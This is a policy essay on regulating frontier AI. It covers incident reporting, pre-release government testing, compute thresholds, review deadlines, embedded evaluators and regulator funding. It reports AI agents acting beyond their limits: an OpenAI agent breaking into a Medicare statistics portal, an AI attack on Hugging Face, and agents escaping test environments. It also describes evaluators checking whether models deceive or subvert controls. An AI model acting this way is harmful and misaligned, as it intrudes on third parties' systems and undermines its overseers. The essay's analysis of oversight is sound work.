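In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the break-in. Australian officials disclosed it on 23 September.

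No pre-release test by a government is likely to have caught this, because the agent reached the site during testing, as Mint reports.

The delay in reporting the Australian break-in may have affected other testers. AISI wrote that its July incident was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world. If OpenAI had noticed the break-in when it happened and told AISI, the institute would have had a strong reason to reconsider open internet access before 25 July. Some of the delay was not concealment, because OpenAI apparently didn't know for weeks what its agent had done. A reporting duty could have shortened the time between OpenAI's discovery in August and its report on 10 September, but shortening the time before the discovery would also have required a duty to monitor agents.

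Governments have started to ask developers to report more. The EU AI Act already includes a reporting duty, and Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

### Testing without the power to act

Some critics think that voluntary testing does harm by weakening the demand for binding rules. Ministers can cite a government institute's work as proof that somebody is watching the companies, even though the companies still make every decision about release. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays when the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that letting companies police their own models without clarifying the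 government's role weakens independent checks.

Britain's record partly fits this account. AISI has existed since 2023 and has produced some of the best public evidence on frontier models, but it still has no power over releases. Britain may have avoided legislation for other reasons, though, such as wanting to stay on good terms with American companies and to distinguish itself from the EU. Nobody can say whether Britain would have passed a law if AISI had not existed.

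Defenders reply that a government has to know what models can do before it regulates them. The British government presented AISI's first trends report in December 2025 as putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of its thinking. A law written without such evidence might set its threshold in the wrong place or require safeguards that don't work. Testing also helps people who have no influence over developers. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to take old systems offline and fix weaknesses within hours instead of days.

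The evidence also appears to reach politicians. According to TRT Haber, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had seen the Zero Energy findings before he said in December that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. His statement falls far short of a law, but defenders of testing predict this kind of effect.

Their argument is weaker on when to stop gathering evidence. The trends report deliberately made no policy recommendations. If a government never says which result would lead it to act, its testers can keep finding more dangerous models without any consequence for the companies. Ministers could set a threshold in advance, such as a rate of unsanctioned attacks above which a developer would have to show that its safeguards work before release. AISI found that OpenAI's normal safeguards were designed to block the behaviour it saw in Astra, so a regulator with the power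 to stop the release might still have allowed it, but a public body would have had to make that decision and explain it.

The case for gathering evidence first also supports at least two legal powers, one to make developers supply their models to testers and one to make them report incidents promptly. Testers cannot produce evidence about a model they never receive, as happened with Mythos 5.1, or about an incident that a company has not reported. A law could grant both powers without letting anyone block a release.

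## Whether frontier AI law can avoid the delays of platform law

A law that gives government testers access to models and prompt incident reports could still work too slowly to matter. Regulators of online platforms lost most of their time to unsettled rules and to companies' rights to answer charges and appeal, which AI developers will also have. But frontier AI differs from platforms in ways that could speed up regulation, and legislators can design the law in several ways to shorten the delays.

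### How far the comparison with platforms holds

A regulator of frontier AI has few companies to watch. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government could assess so few itself rather than build up a market of private assessors. By comparison, the strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to more than 20 platforms and search engines. Having fewer companies to watch reduces the staff a regulator needs but does little to shorten litigation. The Google Shopping case took almost 14 years even though it involved only one company.

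Officials can also test a model before the public uses it. AISI measured GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulated attack before OpenAI released it, whereas nobody could have measured how scam advertisements spread on Facebook before Facebook had users. This advantage is greatest for cyberattacks and weapons. It is smaller for harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which develops over months of use, so a test before release would show little of it.

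National security gives governments a stronger motive to act than they had with platforms. American agencies finished the voluntary testing framework about two months after the president ordered it. But the same motive can also lead them to oppose regulation. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the draft Great American AI Act, argues that a patchwork of state laws would make the United States fall behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

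Developers have asked for rules too. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law requiring government evaluations before release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. These requests deserve some scepticism, because Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in 2019 and Meta has fought regulators in court ever since. OpenAI's blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws first, they could disappear years before the federal tests were ready.

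Models change faster than platforms did, which makes regulators' job harder. The three fines under the Digital Services Act took about two years on average. At METR's long-run rate, the length of task a model can complete grows roughly elevenfold in that time. By the time a regulator fined a developer for testing a model badly, the model would probably no longer be at the frontier.

Companies also use their models internally before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose long before the model was finished, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also tamper with the training of its successor. Platform law has no close equivalent to these pre-release risks, because a social network does little harm until people join it.

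The last difference is how quickly the harm happens. Most platform harm accumulates, so when Google changed its shopping results after seven years, its rivals still benefited in the years that followed. If someone uses a model to release a pathogen, a decision the next day prevents very little. Khan makes the same point about liability, since a court can award damages after such an event but can't undo it. A developer can at least switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.

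Platform law's main tool, a fine after an investigation, is therefore poorly suited to the worst dangers of frontier AI. It may still work for smaller, repeated breaches, such as a missing training data summary.

### Fixed duties with changeable standards

The EU AI Act sets a lasting duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is easier to change than the Act, details how a provider can meet that duty. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

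Under the code's safety chapter, each signatory sets out in a written framework which risks it will accept, tests its models against that framework and reports serious incidents within fixed periods. The first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. A five-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in sooner, but the five days would have started only when the company found out in August.

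This design avoids much of the delay caused by having no specific rule. The Commission took years to establish that Google's treatment of rival shopping services was illegal, whereas a developer that signs the code already knows it must report a breach within five days. The experts can also revise the code without an amendment to the Act.

The code still leaves much open to dispute, because each company writes its own framework and sets its own limits. An official who thinks a limit is too generous has to prove that it falls short of the Act's general duty, and the company can dispute that in court. Khan finds a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint, under which a developer would write the framework, report on it and decide what to redact. She proposes that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator.

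Even flexible standards take time to write. The AI Act called for the code by 2 May 2025, but it came out more than two months late. Khan gives a worse example from the United States, where a 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. American agencies also have to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule, so a duty that a court can enforce will never be as easy to update as voluntary guidance.

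#### Why compute thresholds age

Most legislators decide which models a duty covers by the amount of computing used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is high-impact, and the Illinois audit law starts at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but can measure dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test. The AI Act therefore requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

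The number becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year, and that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. A developer could then reach it with 10²⁵ operations after about two years:

years = log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1

A model with that capability would then fall below the Illinois threshold and be exactly at the European one. Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, more models with no special capabilities cross both thresholds, and the regulator has to spend time on them. The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses after training. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on its simulated network, and a model that can work on a problem longer can often do more.

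The Commission can amend the European threshold on its own and can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. Illinois also requires annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small companies from the law's duties even if they build a dangerous model. A compute threshold works best as an early warning, with capability tests to decide which duties apply. This solves the problem of thresholds becoming outdated, but it again requires testers.

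### Deadlines for government reviews

Under platform law, a company usually keeps selling its product while the regulator investigates, so it can gain from delay. If the review comes before release, the developer earns nothing from the new model until the review ends, so it has good reason to hand over its documents quickly.

Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the American AI Security Act, developers would submit a model to the NSA before its first release and again after substantial changes, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned uses. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

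The weak point is that a developer may release the model if the NSA misses its deadline, which is 30 days or, with an extension, 60. Suppose the agency has three teams that each complete one review a month, and eight models arrive on the same day:

unreviewed models = 8 − (3 teams × 1 review) = 5

After 30 days, five of the eight models could go out unreviewed. If the NSA extends all five reviews, the teams finish three more by day 60, and two models still go out unreviewed. Even that assumes no new models arrive in the second month. If eight arrive every month, the backlog grows and five of every eight go out unreviewed, however long the deadline.

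| Teams | Unreviewed after 30 days | Unreviewed after 60 days, if no more arrive | Unreviewed each month in the long run, if eight keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An extension helps with a sudden rush of models but not with a permanent shortage of review teams. Three teams could review eight models a month only if each review took about 11 days. The NSA could also run a quick automated test on every model and save full reviews for the three that look most dangerous. If the quick test were accurate enough, the other five might be only minor updates.

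OpenAI's blueprint has the same flaw. If the American testing centre, CAISSI, missed its deadline, developers could release a model without penalty. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest. A defender could reply that these limits keep a single government office from deciding what people may use, which Khan accepts is a legitimate aim.

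Khan suggests matching the centre's funding to the number of models it has to evaluate, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late instead of letting the model through. The extension has a political advantage, because a developer that loses sales to a delay has a reason to lobby for a bigger agency. If the model is released when the deadline passes, the developer gains from understaffing and the public bears the risk. But an extension could let an agency hold back a product by doing nothing, so it needs a firm end.

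Legislators should also specify when the review period starts. If it starts when the developer first submits the model, a developer that expects a bad result can send incomplete files and wait for the period to run out. In merger cases, the European Commission can pause its deadline until a company supplies missing information, and an AI law could copy this rule.

A deadline cuts the months that regulators lose to procedure, and a review before release removes most of a company's incentive to stall. Neither measure helps with a shortage of staff or covers what a company does with a model internally before it asks for a review.

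### What the new Congress might pass

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Gottheimer and Lawler will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

The November elections may have improved the bill's chances. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger regulation, puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. On those figures, an AI bill would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. He thinks this is achievable because several Republican senators already want Congress to act on AI.

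President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. To override him, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard unless there is another serious incident. He thinks attaching money for CAISSI to a budget or defence bill is more promising, since the president would find one of those harder to veto.

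Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has her own framework that would require independent audits before release and continuous testing by government and outside experts. Developers would have to give testers the access they need. MeriTalk reports that the framework covers dangers including AI agents that have escaped secure test environments. Continuous testing would cover more than a single review but would take more people.

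Money is therefore the likeliest early result. It would help with the queue, but developers could still decline to submit their models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A review before release comes too late to stop an attack that a model carries out during training. Outside evaluators who work inside the company might see the warning signs earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He promised desks, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*.

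Leicht argued the same month that the US government should secure this access instead of leaving it to the companies. He wants outside evaluators to investigate incidents and to work inside the companies permanently, reading internal messages, checking logs and questioning executives. He thinks the most important decisions are about how a company sets up its training runs, and evaluators cannot see those decisions by testing the finished model.

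Leicht prefers private evaluators to civil servants because the evaluators have expertise that the government lacks, and AI company staff already know and trust them. They belong to none of the federal agencies competing for control of AI policy, so their skills would remain available whichever agency won. Leicht also thinks placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so he proposes political pressure instead. The White House would say that it wants evaluators to have access, and after an incident an official would call the company and ask it to let them in. He expects companies to agree because they don't want to risk their stock market listings or their relations with the administration.

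Later events partly support him. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its programme for outside assessors as part of its commitments under September's White House accord. So political pressure did help outside assessors gain access, but the companies wrote most of the terms.

#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic has gone further so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

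Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so the final terms seem to be an improvement.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business.

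#### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it has six people on site for four months.
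- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also plans to test the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives this six weeks.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment.

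Critics said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what outsiders have missed. An employee with something awkward to report will probably say less if the company is listening.

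Publication has limits too. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions, which is valuable because it shows readers where the gaps are. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short wait makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

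OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site, over three visits. Four months is a clear improvement, though still far from a permanent presence.

#### What embedding can and cannot speed up

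When evaluators work inside a company, people outside it learn of problems sooner. In November, California sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If that count is right, a permanent team with free access to incident logs would have had many chances to notice a pattern before July. A team on a four-month contract to study one training run might have missed it.

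Six evaluators at each of five developers would be only 30 people, but these companies produce far more material than six people can read. The Hugging Face investigators had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Evaluators cannot stop a training run. Under Leicht's plan, the government would have to decide what to do with each warning, so the time between discovery and action would depend on the government. He accepts that this leaves a lot to the president's staff. The same White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so a critic can reasonably doubt that it would act on an unwelcome report.

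Evaluators may also grow too friendly with the people they work beside. Leicht thinks compulsory access would reduce this risk, because evaluators would no longer depend on an invitation. This could plausibly protect their funding and access, but it seems less likely to prevent friendships. Leicht also suggests rotating staff.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in Washington in November, would instead place federal examiners inside the most advanced developers, with full access to models and facilities, much as they work inside large banks and nuclear plants. The same team would find problems and hold public authority, but the government would have to hire specialists it has struggled to recruit.

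### Fees and special pay

The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for their own supervision. Each year the European Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the companies, mostly in proportion to their users in the EU. The Act also sets a ceiling for each company:

maximum fee = 0.05% × worldwide annual net income

A company that makes a €10 billion profit pays at most €5 million, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta complained that it had to cover part of the cost of supervising unprofitable rivals.

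Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting those fees because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court found no fault with the duty to pay, and it left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The fee was meant to fund faster enforcement, but it gave the companies something else to litigate. Legislators could reduce the risk of such challenges by writing the whole method into the law.

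The AI Act did not create such a fee for providers of general-purpose models, and copying the platform formula would work badly. The number of users is a poor guide to the cost of testing, and some AI developers have made losses for years. It would be fairer to charge for each model that needs a review. The 90 testers in the earlier example cost €13.5 million a year, or €2.25 million for each of six developers. Because the platform fee is capped at 0.05% of profit, the Commission could charge a developer that much only if its profit were at least €4.5 billion. If the cap were 0.05% of turnover instead, sales of €4.5 billion would be enough.

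Fees give a regulator a steadier income than an annual budget, which politicians can cut, but they can also make the regulator depend on the industry that pays them. American drug companies negotiate their fees with the Food and Drug Administration every five years, and the same talks set targets for how quickly the agency reviews drugs. Setting fees by a fixed formula would give AI developers less opportunity to bargain over how strictly officials test their models.

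Extra money helps a regulator only if it can use it to hire the right people. OpenAI's blueprint would give the American centre hiring rules like those Congress created for the semiconductor programme. Khan thinks these would speed up recruitment but leave pay below industry levels. American bank regulators are a better model for pay, because the law lets them set salaries outside the usual federal scale.

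The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. If the centre paid each tester $1 million a year, which some technical staff at leading companies already earn, the 90 testers would cost $90 million, leaving $10 million for other staff and computing. At half that pay, $55 million would be left. AISI's recruitment suggests that some specialists would accept the lower figure for the chance to do public work.

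Most people with the right experience have worked for a frontier developer, and many will want to return. Khan therefore wants rules that keep officials out of decisions about their former employers and make them wait before going back. A long wait would deter some candidates, so the centre could keep paying departing testers while they wait. A year's wait would cost $500,000 at the lower salary.
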